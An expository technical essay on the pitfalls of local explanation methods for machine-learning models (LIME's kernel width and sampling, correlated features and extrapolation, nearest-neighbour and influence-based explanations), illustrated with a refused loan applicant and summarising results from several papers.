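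They applied it with a target of 0.9 to a model of mortality risk over twenty years, trained on medical records of 14,407 people. The method produced different widths for the two people they examined. One more year of age raised the predicted risk by 3.56 points for a 65-year-old and by 0.79 for a 49-year-old.

The search assumes that R² falls steadily as the kernel widens. Visani and colleagues support this with Taylor's theorem and the toy curve, but Taylor's theorem only guarantees a good fit close to x. In the cubic example, R² falls to zero and then recovers. A target R² of 0.9 gives s ≈ 0.54 and a tolerable slope of −2.13. A target of 0.5 is met exactly at two widths, s ≈ 0.74 with a slope of −1.35 and s ≈ 2.33 with a slope of +13.3. The search scores both equally, and its preference for a wide kernel favours the second. Gaudel and colleagues also found that R² did not always change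 steadily with the width.

Sometimes no kernel width helps, because LIME draws its samples from the wrong place. The SLDS LMU lecture slides *LIME Pitfalls* summarise an argument by Laugel and colleagues (2018) that when LIME samples the whole input space, features that influence the model everywhere can hide features that matter only near x, even with a narrow kernel. In a decision tree, splits near the root influence more of the input space than splits near the leaves. Laugel and colleagues' example is a random forest trained on two interlocking crescents of points. At every width they tried, LIME's surrogate boundary missed the direction of the forest's steeper boundary near the explained point.

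Their solution finds the closest point that the model puts in the other class and draws samples around it. For the loan applicant, this would describe the nearest part of the boundary between refusal and approval. That is useful for advice on a new application, but it doesn't explain why the score was 0.42.

The slides also cover Gower distance, which has no width to set. Under it, distant points keep some weight, so the explanation becomes more global than local.

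### A good average fit can be wrong for the applicant

R² averages the surrogate's errors over the whole neighbourhood, but the applicant cares about the error at one point. In a credit example from SLDS LMU, a random forest gave a customer a probability of 0.143, while a linear surrogate with three features gave 0.283. Such a gap can arise even when the model f is linear. In the setting of *Explaining the Explainer*, the surrogate's value at x approaches the weighted average of f over all samples in the same bins as x, which generally differs from f(x).

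*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) measures the consequences. Inputs are described by features with the values −1 and +1, and the model's output is scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Here f is the model, g is the explanation, x is the input being explained and z is a neighbour. The fidelity error is the average of ¼(g(z) − f(z))² over the neighbourhood. The relevance error is the average of ¼(f(z) − f(x))² over only the neighbours with g(z) = g(x). For a yes/no decision, the relevance error is the share of people with the same g value as the applicant who get a different decision from the model.

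The first error can be low while the second is high. Suppose most of the bank's decisions depend on income, but it refused this applicant because of a rare combination of debts. A surrogate based on income predicts most of her neighbours correctly, but income does not explain her refusal, because the bank approves most people with her income.

Koriche and colleagues therefore require the surrogate to be anchored, meaning that g(x) = f(x). For an anchored surrogate with at most k non-zero weights, they prove that

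relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))ᵏ × fidelity error.

Here, unlike in LIME, a larger σ means a narrower neighbourhood. The proof starts with the neighbours for which g(z) = g(x) = f(x). For these, the surrogate's error is exactly the difference between f(z) and f(x). Each feature keeps its value with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)), so these neighbours make up at least (1 + e^(−σ))^(−k) of the neighbourhood. Their average error is at most the overall average error divided by that share. The first step requires anchoring.

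The experiments used neural networks trained on 16 tabular datasets, with ten inputs from each, five features per explanation and 5,000 samples. At σ = 1, each feature changed with a probability of 27%. LIME's surrogate differed from f(x) in all 160 cases, and the average gap per dataset ranged from 0.026 to 0.783. The gap exceeded 1 in 7 of the 80 classification cases. The labels are −1 and +1, so the classes are 2 apart, not 1 as the paper implies. A gap above 1 still gives the wrong class unless the surrogate overshoots the correct label.

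The table compares LIME with the exact anchored method on four of the datasets:

| Dataset | Fidelity error: LIME | Fidelity error: anchored | Relevance error: LIME | Relevance error: anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Approval | 0.108 | 0.107 | 0.043 | 0.007 |
| COMPAS | 0.095 | 0.106 | 0.137 | 0.070 |
| Nomao | 0.190 | 0.227 | 0.405 | 0.225 |
| California Housing | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.017 |

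LIME's relevance error was higher on 15 of the 16 datasets and equal on the other, with a median ratio of 1.3. On the four datasets where Koriche and colleagues varied the number of samples, their methods did better with 100 samples than LIME did with 100,000.

The size of the disadvantage is less certain than its direction. Results varied widely between inputs, and on Nomao the standard deviation of LIME's relevance error was 0.244 across only ten inputs. The classifiers returned only labels, whereas users normally give LIME a probability to explain. The new methods were also designed to improve relevance, which measures whether the named features are enough to account for the prediction. An explanation can do well on relevance and still misstate how much the score would change if the debt fell.

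Gaudel and colleagues had recommended R² for choosing the width, because it peaked where explanations best recovered the features that simple models use. The two findings are compatible, since R² can help choose between widths for the same method, but a high value does not guarantee that the surrogate is right at x. Comparing g(x) with f(x) checks this without extra queries. If the model gives the applicant 0.42 and the surrogate gives her 0.60, the surrogate's coefficients add up to a score at which the bank would have lent.

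## What happens when the perturbed inputs are unrealistic

A surrogate can match f at the applicant's own record and still be fitted to records that no real person could have. Each coefficient reflects how f's output differs between samples with a feature on and samples with it off, so its meaning depends on what LIME substitutes for the feature and how f behaves on the resulting input.

### What a switch turns off

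For images, LIME by default replaces a switched-off superpixel with its own average colour, though the user can choose a fixed colour such as black. Suppose a photograph shows a grey boat on grey water, and one superpixel contains the hull and some of the water. A coefficient of 0.3 for that superpixel means that the "boat" score falls when both are replaced. A model that recognises hulls and a model that relies on water can both produce this coefficient. More samples won't distinguish the two models, because LIME never replaces the hull without also replacing that water.

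Splitting an object across several superpixels can also shrink the coefficients LIME gives them. *What does LIME really see in images?* analyses a model that returns 1 if every pixel of a fixed shape is bright, and 0 otherwise, and uses black as the replacement colour. If the shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel gets a coefficient of 1 and the others get 0. If the shape crosses p superpixels and the kernel is wide, each of them gets about 1/2ᵖ⁻¹, even one that contains only a sliver of the shape.

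Garreau and Mardaoui consider this division reasonable, since only relevant patches receive weight. But the total weight shrinks as the number of patches, p, grows. Two patches get 0.5 each, while five get 0.06 each, or 0.31 together. They also prove that LIME's explanation of a sum of models is the sum of its explanations of each model. If a model gives 0.8 for a shape spread over five patches and 0.2 for another shape inside one patch, the five patches get 0.05 each and the single patch gets 0.2. LIME therefore ranks the single patch first, even though its shape contributes less to the prediction.

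Replacing a superpixel with its average colour can hide a feature the model relies on. For a linear model, a superpixel's coefficient is the sum over its pixels of the model's weight times the difference between the pixel and its replacement. A patch of clear sky is almost the same colour as its average, so its coefficient is close to zero even if the model relies heavily on blue sky. Such patches are common because the segmentation groups pixels of similar colour.

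*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) describes how LIME perturbs a text by removing about half of its distinct words on average, deleting every copy of each. Suppose a long restaurant review contains the phrase "the food was not good", and a simple model returns 1 for a review that has "good" without "not", and 0 otherwise. The review scores 0. With a wide kernel, the paper's formulas give coefficients of about +0.5 for "good" and −0.5 for "not". Yet deleting only "good" from the actual review leaves the score at 0. The +0.5 comes entirely from samples in which LIME had already deleted "not", turning the review into a favourable one that the customer did not write.

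Some versions of LIME replace a word with a placeholder such as "UNK" instead of deleting it, according to the survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025). This keeps the remaining words in their positions, but the placeholder may be rare in the model's training data.

In a table, a feature is "off" when its value falls in another bin. In the income example, the third quartile runs from €25,000 to about €31,700. Suppose the applicant earns €31,600, and a model adds 0.10 to the score above €31,700 and nothing below. If the other columns enter the score separately, the coefficient of "income in third quartile" is the average amount added inside the bin minus the average over the other three, 0 − 0.10/3 ≈ −0.03. Earning just over €100 more would raise her score by 0.10, but her coefficient is the same as that of someone who earns €25,100. Because "off" pools much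 poorer people with slightly richer ones, she can't tell from the sign whether a higher income would help.

### Two nearly identical columns

Correlated columns cause trouble even when each switch has a clear meaning. Take again a form that records income twice, here as annual income and as monthly pay multiplied by twelve. To keep the arithmetic short, let both columns take only the values €20,000 and €40,000. The applicant has €40,000 in both, and "off" means €20,000. Three models give these scores:

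| Income | Annualised pay | Occurs in the data | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €40,000 | €40,000 | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| €20,000 | €20,000 | Yes | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| €40,000 | €20,000 | No | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| €20,000 | €40,000 | No | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| **LIME coefficient of income** | | | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| **LIME coefficient of pay** | | | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

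The models make the same prediction for every real applicant, so testing their accuracy on real data can't distinguish them. Yet in LIME's explanations, income helps the applicant under model A and hurts under model C. In each column, the two coefficients add up to 0.20, the difference between the predictions for the two real records. LIME splits this difference between the coefficients according to the model's predictions for the two impossible records.

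The checks from the earlier sections detect nothing here. All three models are linear in the switches, so R² is 1, the surrogate equals f at the applicant's record, and every seed gives the same answer. A narrower kernel doesn't help either, because the impossible records differ from the applicant's in only one switch and so are closer to hers than the other real record is.

Ordinary training can produce a model similar to Model C. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear regression with pairwise interactions to the Boston Housing data, which has 506 records and 13 features. The regression had an R² of about 0.92 on held-out houses, better than their neural network and random forest. They then explained it with SHAP, which also combines the features of different houses into mixed records.

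One house had a market value of 8.8 and a predicted value of 6.0, on a scale where the average house is worth about 22.5. SHAP gave its property-tax column an attribution of 448. SHAP computed this number by running the regression on mixed records, and some of the predictions were far outside the range of house prices, including one of −1,000. Across the dataset, attributions for highway access went as low as about −400.

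In the same analysis, extrapolation had little effect on the neural network and the random forest. This makes sense for the forest, which predicts averages of training outputs and so can't leave their range, whereas products of features can grow without limit. Correlation in the data therefore doesn't by itself show that an explanation is wrong, because the error depends on how the particular model extrapolates.

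### How far the extrapolation argument applies to LIME

The best-known version of this criticism is *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019), first released by Hooker and Mentch as *Please Stop Permuting Features*. It concerns a different method, permutation importance, which shuffles one column across a whole dataset and measures how much the model's accuracy falls. If a model uses both gender and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column makes men as likely as women to be recorded as pregnant, so the model is tested on pregnant men.

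Hooker and colleagues generated data from a formula with ten features, so the correct ranking of the features was known. Five features had a weight of 1, and the others had weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. They trained linear models, random forests and neural networks on 2,000 records and repeated the simulation 50 times. With independent features, all three kinds of model gave the correct ranking. When the first two features had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks ranked them above the other features of weight 1, and often above the feature of weight 1.2. The linear models still ranked all the features correctly. Hooker and colleagues conclude that a large bias requires both correlated features and a flexible model.

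A smaller simulation shows how the bias arises. The output depended only on x₁, but x₂ was strongly correlated with x₁. A random forest learned this relationship well where there were training points. Where x₁ was high and x₂ was low, there were almost none, so each tree based its prediction on points from one end of the data or the other. Some trees therefore responded to x₂, and shuffling made this irrelevant variable look important. Neural networks failed differently. Predictions from networks trained on separate draws of the data varied much more in the empty corners than among the training points.

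By default, LIME doesn't stay close to the input when it queries f. Hooker and colleagues exempt it from the criticism on the grounds that it does, which is reasonable for a version that adds a little noise. Image LIME switches each superpixel off with probability one half, and under the default kernel given in *What does LIME really see in images?*, a half-erased photograph still has a weight of about 0.50. Text LIME deletes half the distinct words on average, and tabular LIME draws each column from its full spread in the training data. SLDS LMU lists sampling as a pitfall because the usual schemes ignore correlation between features, so LIME may fit the surrogate to unlikely points.

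An attack by Slack and colleagues (2020) uses LIME's unrealistic samples to hide a biased model. These samples can differ enough from real records for a classifier to tell them apart. As SLDS LMU summarises the attack, a dishonest developer trains such a classifier, then deploys a system that uses a biased model for real records and a harmless one for everything else. A loan model could then discriminate by the length of an applicant's parental leave while LIME's explanations show only innocent features.

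The mechanism therefore applies to LIME, but LIME's bias need not go in the same direction. Hooker and colleagues compare each ranking with the formula that generated the data, while LIME explains the fitted f, including any odd behaviour in regions without data. Their result is good evidence that perturbing features independently means querying a model where the data did not constrain it, but it does not show that LIME overrates correlated features. In the three loan models, the coefficient of income was 0.20, 0.10 or −0.20, depending on how the model extrapolated.

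### What theory says about image and text LIME

Mathematical analysis can show what LIME returns with unlimited samples, at least for simple models. For an image model that is linear in the pixels, the superpixel formula holds at every kernel width. The coefficient it gives equals the sum of the integrated gradients over the superpixel, if integrated gradients uses LIME's replacement image as its reference.

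For other models, the link to integrated gradients is approximate. The approximation should hold if, on LIME's samples, f is close to the linear function whose weights are the gradients averaged along the path from the reference image. Garreau and Mardaoui tested this on 1,000 images per model by comparing the five superpixels with the largest positive values from each method. The last column gives the Jaccard index of the two lists. For a photograph with 60 superpixels, two random lists of five would have an index of about 0.05.

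| Model | Images | Agreement on the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Network with one hidden layer | CIFAR-10 | 0.99 |
| Network with 12 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.71 |
| MobileNetV2 | Large photographs | 0.43 |
| DenseNet121 | Large photographs | 0.42 |
| InceptionV3 | Large photographs | 0.35 |

The network with one hidden layer was right on only 35% of images, so its near-perfect agreement is weak evidence about useful models. An agreement score of 0.35 means that the two lists typically share two or three of their five superpixels. Some of the disagreement may be LIME's sampling noise, since each explanation used 1,000 samples. Even the superpixels that appeared on both lists had quite different coefficients.

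The approximation also holds only for smooth models. For a random forest, whose output changes in steps, the integrated gradients are zero while LIME's coefficients generally are not. LIME may therefore highlight different patches from integrated gradients for an InceptionV3 classifier. Where the two methods agree, they may share a fault, because both depend on the same replacement image.

Mardaoui and Garreau carried out the matching analysis for text. They assume that the model receives TF-IDF values, which are high for words that are frequent in the document and rare elsewhere, and which are scaled so that each document's vector has length 1. For a linear model with a wide kernel, the coefficient of a word is approximately

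1.36 × (the model's weight on the word) × (the word's TF-IDF value).

The factor of 1.36 comes from unrealistic samples. When LIME deletes half of a review, the scaling increases the TF-IDF values of the remaining words, so each word appears to contribute more than it does in the full text. The factor is roughly the same for every word, so their ranking doesn't change. In a test on a document with 29 distinct words, 100 LIME runs at the default width closely matched the prediction.

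Mardaoui and Garreau also analysed small decision trees, including one that returned 1 if a review contained "food", or if it contained both "about" and "everything". For a long review with all three words and a wide kernel, their formulas give LIME coefficients of roughly 0.7 for "food", 0.2 for each of the other two and almost nothing for the rest. They take this as evidence that LIME gives meaningful explanations of simple models, and it does find the right words. But deleting "about" from the full review would not change the prediction, since "food" alone is enough. The 0.2 for "about" comes from perturbed samples where "food" has been deleted.

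The kernel width can also change the sign of a coefficient. For one review, the coefficient of "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2, close to the default of 0.25. The theory also covers only models that take word counts as input. A network that processes words in order may respond to a sentence with missing words in ways that no TF-IDF model can.

### Making the samples realistic

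The most direct remedy for tabular data is to fit the surrogate to real records near x, as DLIME does. This requires enough nearby records, and it discards the perturbed inputs that distinguished the three loan models. On the two real records, any two coefficients that add up to 0.20 fit perfectly, and LIME's ridge penalty would make each one about 0.10. The explanation would therefore be the same for models A, B and C, even though model A ignores pay.

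Another option is to generate new values that are consistent with the rest of the record. This requires knowing the distribution of each column given all the others. Hooker and colleagues could calculate it in their simulation because they had designed the data, but they say this is rarely if ever possible in practice. Otherwise, the distribution has to be estimated with a second model, which can also be wrong.

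Borgonovo and colleagues propose one such generator. It converts each column to a normal distribution, predicts the column from the others, shuffles the prediction errors between records, and converts the results back. They prove that the new records follow the original distribution if the converted columns are jointly normal, an assumption called a Gaussian copula. Under the same assumption, a second method should give the same importance scores. It uses "knockoffs", which are artificial copies of the columns that preserve their correlations.

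The two methods disagreed on the Boston regression. Unrestricted shuffling gave the residential-zoning column an importance of about 220. The first method reduced this to 0.72 and the second to 54. A 75-fold difference between two realistic samplers means the assumption fails for these data or at least one of the estimates is poor. Before trusting an explanation based on generated records, a developer should compare several generators and check whether a classifier can tell their records from real ones.

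Even a perfect generator of realistic inputs changes what is being measured. Sarpong and Commey point out that replacing a feature independently and replacing it conditionally on the others give the same values only when the features are independent. In Hooker and colleagues' formula, x₁ has a weight of 1 whatever its correlation with x₂. Its conditional importance, as Borgonovo and colleagues calculate it, falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when that correlation rises from 0 to 0.9, because x₂ already supplies most of the information. Conditional importance is a sensible measure of what a feature adds to the dataset, but a poor measure of how strongly f responds to that feature.

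For images, the equivalent is generative infill, where a second network fills the erased patch with plausible content. The result looks more natural than a grey hole, but if a ship's hull is erased, the network may use the visible bow and stern to paint it back in. The score would then barely change, so the hull would seem unimportant. If the network paints a pier instead, the coefficient also includes the pier's effect on the score. A developer would have to check that the object is gone from the infilled images and repeat the explanation with another infill network.

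If the patches follow the outlines of objects, a coefficient can refer to the hull alone, but an image with a grey hull-shaped hole is still unrealistic. The choice of patches also affects the coefficients, as with the shape detector, and outlines that make sense to a person may not match what the model uses. Running LIME on two or three segmentations shows how much the coefficients depend on this choice.

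A simpler remedy for nearly identical columns is to give them one shared switch, which requires no model of the data. LIME would then compare only the two real records and report 0.20 for income and pay together under all three models, instead of presenting an arbitrary split between them as a finding. Hooker and colleagues similarly recommend removing or permuting correlated features in pairs and retraining the model. However, the developer has to decide which columns belong together and loses any information about each one separately.

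The outputs f(z), which LIME already computes, can also help detect unrealistic inputs. Borgonovo and colleagues plot the predictions for altered records against those for real ones, which makes an impossible prediction, such as a house price of −1,000, easy to spot. The check is less useful for a classifier, because its probabilities stay between 0 and 1 however strange the input is.

### Questions about the function

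A good reply to all these objections is that someone may legitimately want to know what f returns for an input that never occurs. Hooker and colleagues partly accept this. Their criticism is about using a model to learn about relationships in the data, which they distinguish from a "model audit", a summary of how a fixed model behaves.

An auditor who wants to know whether the bank's model uses the pay column should change pay and leave income alone, even though no applicant has such a record. Only these impossible records show that model A ignores pay and that model C penalises a high income. A sampler that drew only realistic records would hide this defect, which matters in practice because a typing error or a redesigned form can send the model an impossible record.

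But knowing how f behaves on an impossible record does not establish how it treats real people. The attack by Slack and colleagues makes a model behave differently on real records and on LIME's samples, and a model that extrapolates badly can do the same by accident. An auditor who finds no effect of parental leave on LIME's samples still has to test the model on real records, for instance by comparing applicants who differ in parental leave but little else.

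The applicant usually wants to know how a real change in her circumstances would affect her score. If she moves to a job that pays €20,000, both her income and her pay will fall, and model C will lower her score by 0.20. The income coefficient of −0.20 describes the function correctly, but it would mislead her into thinking that earning less raises her score.

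## Why the nearest training examples may not explain a prediction

All the examples in a nearest-neighbour explanation come from the training data, so none of them can be an impossible record. The refused loan applicant would see similar past applicants and what happened to their loans. But someone has to choose how to measure similarity, and a different choice can show her an applicant who repaid instead of one who didn't.

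### The procedure

*Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) applies the method to a neural network that classifies single heartbeats from an electrocardiogram (ECG) as normal or as one of three abnormal types. The procedure has five steps.

1. **Choose a layer.** The heartbeat system uses the last hidden layer, which has 32 activations.
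2. **Embed the training set.** The network processes all 81,123 training heartbeats, and the system stores 32 numbers for each.
3. **Choose a distance and a number of neighbours, k.** Here these are Euclidean distance and 50.
4. **Retrieve.** The system embeds the new heartbeat and finds the 50 closest training heartbeats.
5. **Show them.** The doctor sees a histogram of the neighbours' labels, a row of dots ordered by similarity, and the traces laid over each other.

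How distance is measured determines how much the explanation can reveal about the model. Distances between raw inputs don't involve the model, so any two models trained on the same data would get the same neighbours. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) describes several ways to make the distance depend on the model. A developer can compare inputs by their activations in a hidden layer, weight each input feature by its importance to the network, or compare the inputs' saliency maps. With the last option, any fault in the maps also affects which neighbours are chosen. Poché and colleagues find no agreement in the literature on which approach is best.

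The heartbeat system shows the order of the neighbours but not their distances, because a doctor couldn't interpret a distance between activations. The doctor can compare the traces by eye, but can't tell how close two heartbeats are in the network's activations. *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* raises a related problem, using the example of a journal rated B. Pointing to a similar journal with a B explains little if the difference between the two might be large enough to justify an A.

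### Illustration or surrogate

When the neighbours serve as an illustration, they show which training examples the network represents similarly to the input. This is true by construction if the embedding is the network's own. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) claims only this, under the heading "Similarity not causation". When the neighbours serve as a surrogate for the network, their vote should also match its prediction, f(x).

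The two uses are easy to confuse. When doctors tried the heartbeat system, it gave them the majority label of the 50 neighbours as its prediction. The neighbours fully explain that vote, but the reported accuracy of 98.3% is for the network's own output, which may differ from the vote.

A vote among the nearest training examples can also count either the outcomes recorded in the training data or the model's predictions for the same people. The distinction matters for Dodge's (2022) argument, in *Position*, that examples are a sound explanation only for models that themselves work by nearest neighbours. Dodge cites a user study he co-authored on predicting whether defendants will reoffend. The explanations reported how many people with identical features had reoffended. In 16% of test cases, fewer than half of those people had the label that the model predicted, so the explanation contradicted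 the prediction.

However, a deterministic model gives identical inputs identical predictions, so a vote of the model's own predictions would have been unanimous every time. The 16% therefore measures how often the model's predictions differ from the recorded outcomes, which an auditor may well want to know, and not how poorly neighbours approximate the model.

### A small change of scale can change the label

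Suppose the query is at (0, 0), training example A is at (1, 0) with the label +, and training example B is at (0, 1.1) with the label −. A is nearest, at a distance of 1 rather than 1.1, so the explanation shows a +. If the second axis shrinks by 10%, B moves to (0, 0.99) and becomes the nearest example. The explanation now shows a −, although the query, the training data and the model f have not changed. Any shrinkage of more than about 9.1% has the same effect.

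In a table, the scale of an axis depends on a choice such as whether to divide debt by its standard deviation or by its range. In a network, training sets the scale, but part of it is arbitrary. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Multiplying the incoming weights and bias of one such unit by 0.9, and dividing its outgoing weights by 0.9, leaves the network's output the same for every input but makes one axis of the embedding 10% shorter. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore return different nearest examples, one A and the other B, with opposite labels. Cosine similarity doesn't solve this, because it ignores only the overall length of a vector and still depends on the scale of each axis.

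A developer can repeat the retrieval with several reasonable scalings, distances and layers and report how often the label changes. A larger k also helps. In the example, k = 2 gives a tie, which describes the evidence more fairly than either label. But each additional neighbour is less similar to the query than the last, and few people will read 50 examples closely.

Dodge points out that leaving out a column can also reorder the neighbours, and that data about people always leave something out. This is a good reason to doubt that the past applicant is comparable with the new one, but a weaker reason to doubt that the neighbours explain f, since f doesn't use the missing columns either.

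### Crowded distances and hubs

In high dimensions, the nearest example may be hardly nearer than the rest. Suppose that inputs have d independent coordinates, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and take a query x of typical length. The squared distances from x to the training points then have a mean of 2d and a standard deviation of √(6d), so

standard deviation / mean = √(1.5/d).

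The ratio is 22% for d = 32 and 2.2% for d = 3,072, the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 photograph. Among 10,000 training points in 3,072 dimensions, the nearest would be only about 4% closer to the query than the average point, and the second nearest about 0.3% further away than the nearest. Very small differences in distance therefore decide which example the user sees.

Real data are less extreme because the number of independent directions is usually well below d. Neighbouring pixels are correlated, and a trained network tends to group inputs of the same class. The formula is still a reason to compare the nearest distance with the typical distance in the actual embedding, which takes little extra computation.

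The same calculation shows why some training points, called hubs, are neighbours of very many others. The squared distance between x and a training point z is ‖x‖² + ‖z‖² − 2x·z. The term ‖z‖² accounts for a third of the variance in a query's squared distances to the training points, and it is the same for every query. Points near the centre of the data are therefore more likely to be among the nearest neighbours of any query. When d is large, a point whose ‖z‖² is two standard deviations below average is among the nearest 1% for about 7.6% of queries, compared with about one query in 100,000 for a point two standard deviations above average. A few unremarkable past applicants could therefore appear in a large share of the bank's explanations.

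Dot products produce a different kind of hub, because a dot product is the cosine of the angle between two vectors multiplied by both their lengths. An example whose vector is ten times as long as the others therefore scores higher than a perfectly aligned example whenever its cosine with the query exceeds 0.1. On CIFAR-10, Hanawa and colleagues found that several measures based on dot products kept selecting the same few training images with very long vectors, whatever the class of the test image. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on length, so it gives long vectors no such advantage.

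### Consistency and sufficiency

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define two measures of how well explanations account for a model's predictions. Both draw a second input x′ at random from the inputs that arise in practice:

consistency at x = Pr[f(x′) = f(x), given that x′ has the same explanation as x]

sufficiency at x = Pr[f(x′) = f(x), given that the explanation of x also applies to x′]

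Averaging over x gives a score for the whole system.

With a single nearest neighbour, the explanation is one training example, p. Suppose 100 new applicants all have the same past applicant p as their nearest neighbour, and the model refuses 90 of them and approves 10. Consistency is 0.90 for each refused applicant and 0.10 for each approved one, so the average over all 100 is 0.82.

Sufficiency requires a rule for when p applies to someone. If p applies to everyone whose nearest neighbour is p, the two measures are equal, but nobody can check the rule without access to all the stored examples. A rule that p applies to everyone within a fixed distance τ of p is easier to check. Sufficiency is then the share of those people who get the same decision as the applicant.

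Neither formula uses the label of p. If the model refuses all 100 applicants but p's loan was approved, consistency is still a perfect 1. A developer who uses neighbours as a surrogate therefore also needs the match rate that Yadav and Chaudhuri measured.

Estimating the two measures can take a lot of data. The estimator groups test inputs by explanation and checks how often the other members of a group get the same prediction. An explanation that appears only once counts as zero. Dasgupta and colleagues tested the estimator on a decision tree with 2,048 leaves that served as its own explanation, so the true score was 1. The estimate reached 0.9 only with 4,300 records. They saw similar trends with nearest neighbours.

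A theorem by Dasgupta and colleagues guarantees that faithfulness can be estimated with a mean squared error of at most ε using N·(12/ε)·log(3/ε) test inputs, where N is the number of possible explanations. If each explanation is the single nearest of 50,000 training examples and ε = 0.1, that is about 20 million inputs, though fewer may be enough. But if the explanation is a list of 50 neighbours, two inputs will rarely share the same list, and Dasgupta and colleagues prove that faithfulness can be impossible to verify when every explanation is different. Retrieving neighbours from a small set of typical examples makes the system easier to test, but the neighbours are less similar to the input.

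### Three minimal tests

Hanawa and colleagues compared 14 similarity measures on two image, two text and two tabular datasets, using logistic regression and neural networks. They repeated each test ten times with 500 test inputs. The first test requires the ranking of training examples to change when random weights replace the learned ones. The second requires the top-ranked example to belong to the class the model predicted. For the third, they randomly merged the original classes into two large ones, trained a model on these, and required the top example to come from the same original class as the test input.

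The table gives the results for eight of the measures. The last two columns show the average share of test inputs that passed.

| Measure | Depends on the weights | Same class | Same original class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance, raw inputs | No | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Euclidean distance, last layer | Yes | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Cosine, last layer | Yes | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Cosine, all layers | No | 0.87 | 0.74 |
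| Dot product, last layer | No | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Influence function | Yes | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Relative influence | Yes | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Gradient cosine | Yes | 0.996 | 0.75 |

Hanawa and colleagues recommend the gradient cosine, the only measure that did well on all three tests. It is the cosine of the angle between the loss gradients of two examples, taken with respect to the model's weights. Two examples score highly if training on one would change the weights in a similar direction to training on the other.

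Its near-perfect score on the second test is less impressive than it looks, because the gradient for a training example depends on that example's label. For linear logistic regression, Hanawa and colleagues show that the gradient cosine equals cos(r, r′)·cos(x, x′), where r is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with a 1 for the label and 0 elsewhere. With two classes, cos(r, r′) is 1 if the labels match and −1 if they don't. If all features are positive, as pixel values usually are, an example with the other label can never rank first. The measure then returns the most similar raw input among the examples with the predicted label, and the model's weights affect the choice only through that label.

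In deep networks, however, Hanawa and colleagues found that the label-related factor alone did no better than chance on the third test, so the rest of the gradient must contribute something. They present the second and third tests as minimal requirements for plausibility, but a measure can pass both without showing why the model made its prediction.

### Similar examples and influential examples

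The past applicant most similar to the new one may have had almost no effect on her score. A training example's influence is how much the prediction, or its loss, would change if the model were retrained without that example. If the most similar record appears twice in the training data, each copy may have little influence because removing one leaves the other in place. An example that the model already predicts well also has little influence. In logistic regression, each example contributes to the gradient of the loss in proportion to its error. A past applicant who repaid after a prediction of 0.99 has an error of 0.01. One who repaid after a prediction of 0.10 has an error of 0.90 and, if their input vectors have the same length, contributes 90 times as much.

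Retraining once per example is rarely affordable, so influence functions estimate the effect from a single trained model:

influence of example i = g(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(i),

where each g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, found that the top examples by this formula were often outliers or mislabelled. For 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, just 2,279 different training images took first place, and the model gave their labels an average probability of only 0.43. RelatIF divides each influence by the size of the change that the example causes in the model. This raised the number of different images to 8,264 and their average probability to 0.92.

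RelatIF's results also look more sensible than those of influence functions. For the surname Vasyukov, which a network had classified as Russian, influence functions returned Russian names that the network mistook for Japanese, while RelatIF returned names ending in "kov", such as Gasyukov. But RelatIF measures something different, since it finds examples whose effect on this prediction is large relative to their effect on the whole model.

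Barshan and colleagues compared both lists with the nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance, for lists of 1 to 20 examples:

| Overlap with nearest neighbours | Logistic regression, MNIST | Neural network, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 1.3–2.7% | 0.67–1.24% |
| RelatIF | 26–35% | 2.6–5.6% |

Neighbours may still have some influence when overlap is low. For each of 100 test images, Barshan and colleagues also retrained the MNIST model after removing one training image. Removing the nearest neighbour raised the loss on the test image by 0.0048 on average, compared with 0.0106 for the image ranked highest by influence functions and about 0.0085 for the one ranked highest by RelatIF. The standard errors were about 0.0025, so even the gap between 0.0048 and 0.0106 is uncertain. The paper doesn't report the effect of removing a random image, which would show how much of the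 0.0048 is specific to neighbours.

Influence estimates are themselves an unreliable standard for judging retrieval. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) explains that the formula assumes training reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with neural networks, and that the usual mathematical fixes shift the estimate away from the effect of removing an example. The paper also notes that this effect is sensitive to randomness in retraining, and that removing examples one at a time can miss their combined effect. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the real effects of reweighting or filtering the data.

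### Retrieval against influence in language models

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) compared textual similarity and influence for factual statements. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters and gave it prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country". For each of 5,415 facts, they searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences with their own influence method, TrackStar, and with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query. They then checked whether the top ten sentences from each method stated the fact, and measured how much one extra training step on each sentence raised the probability of the correct answer.

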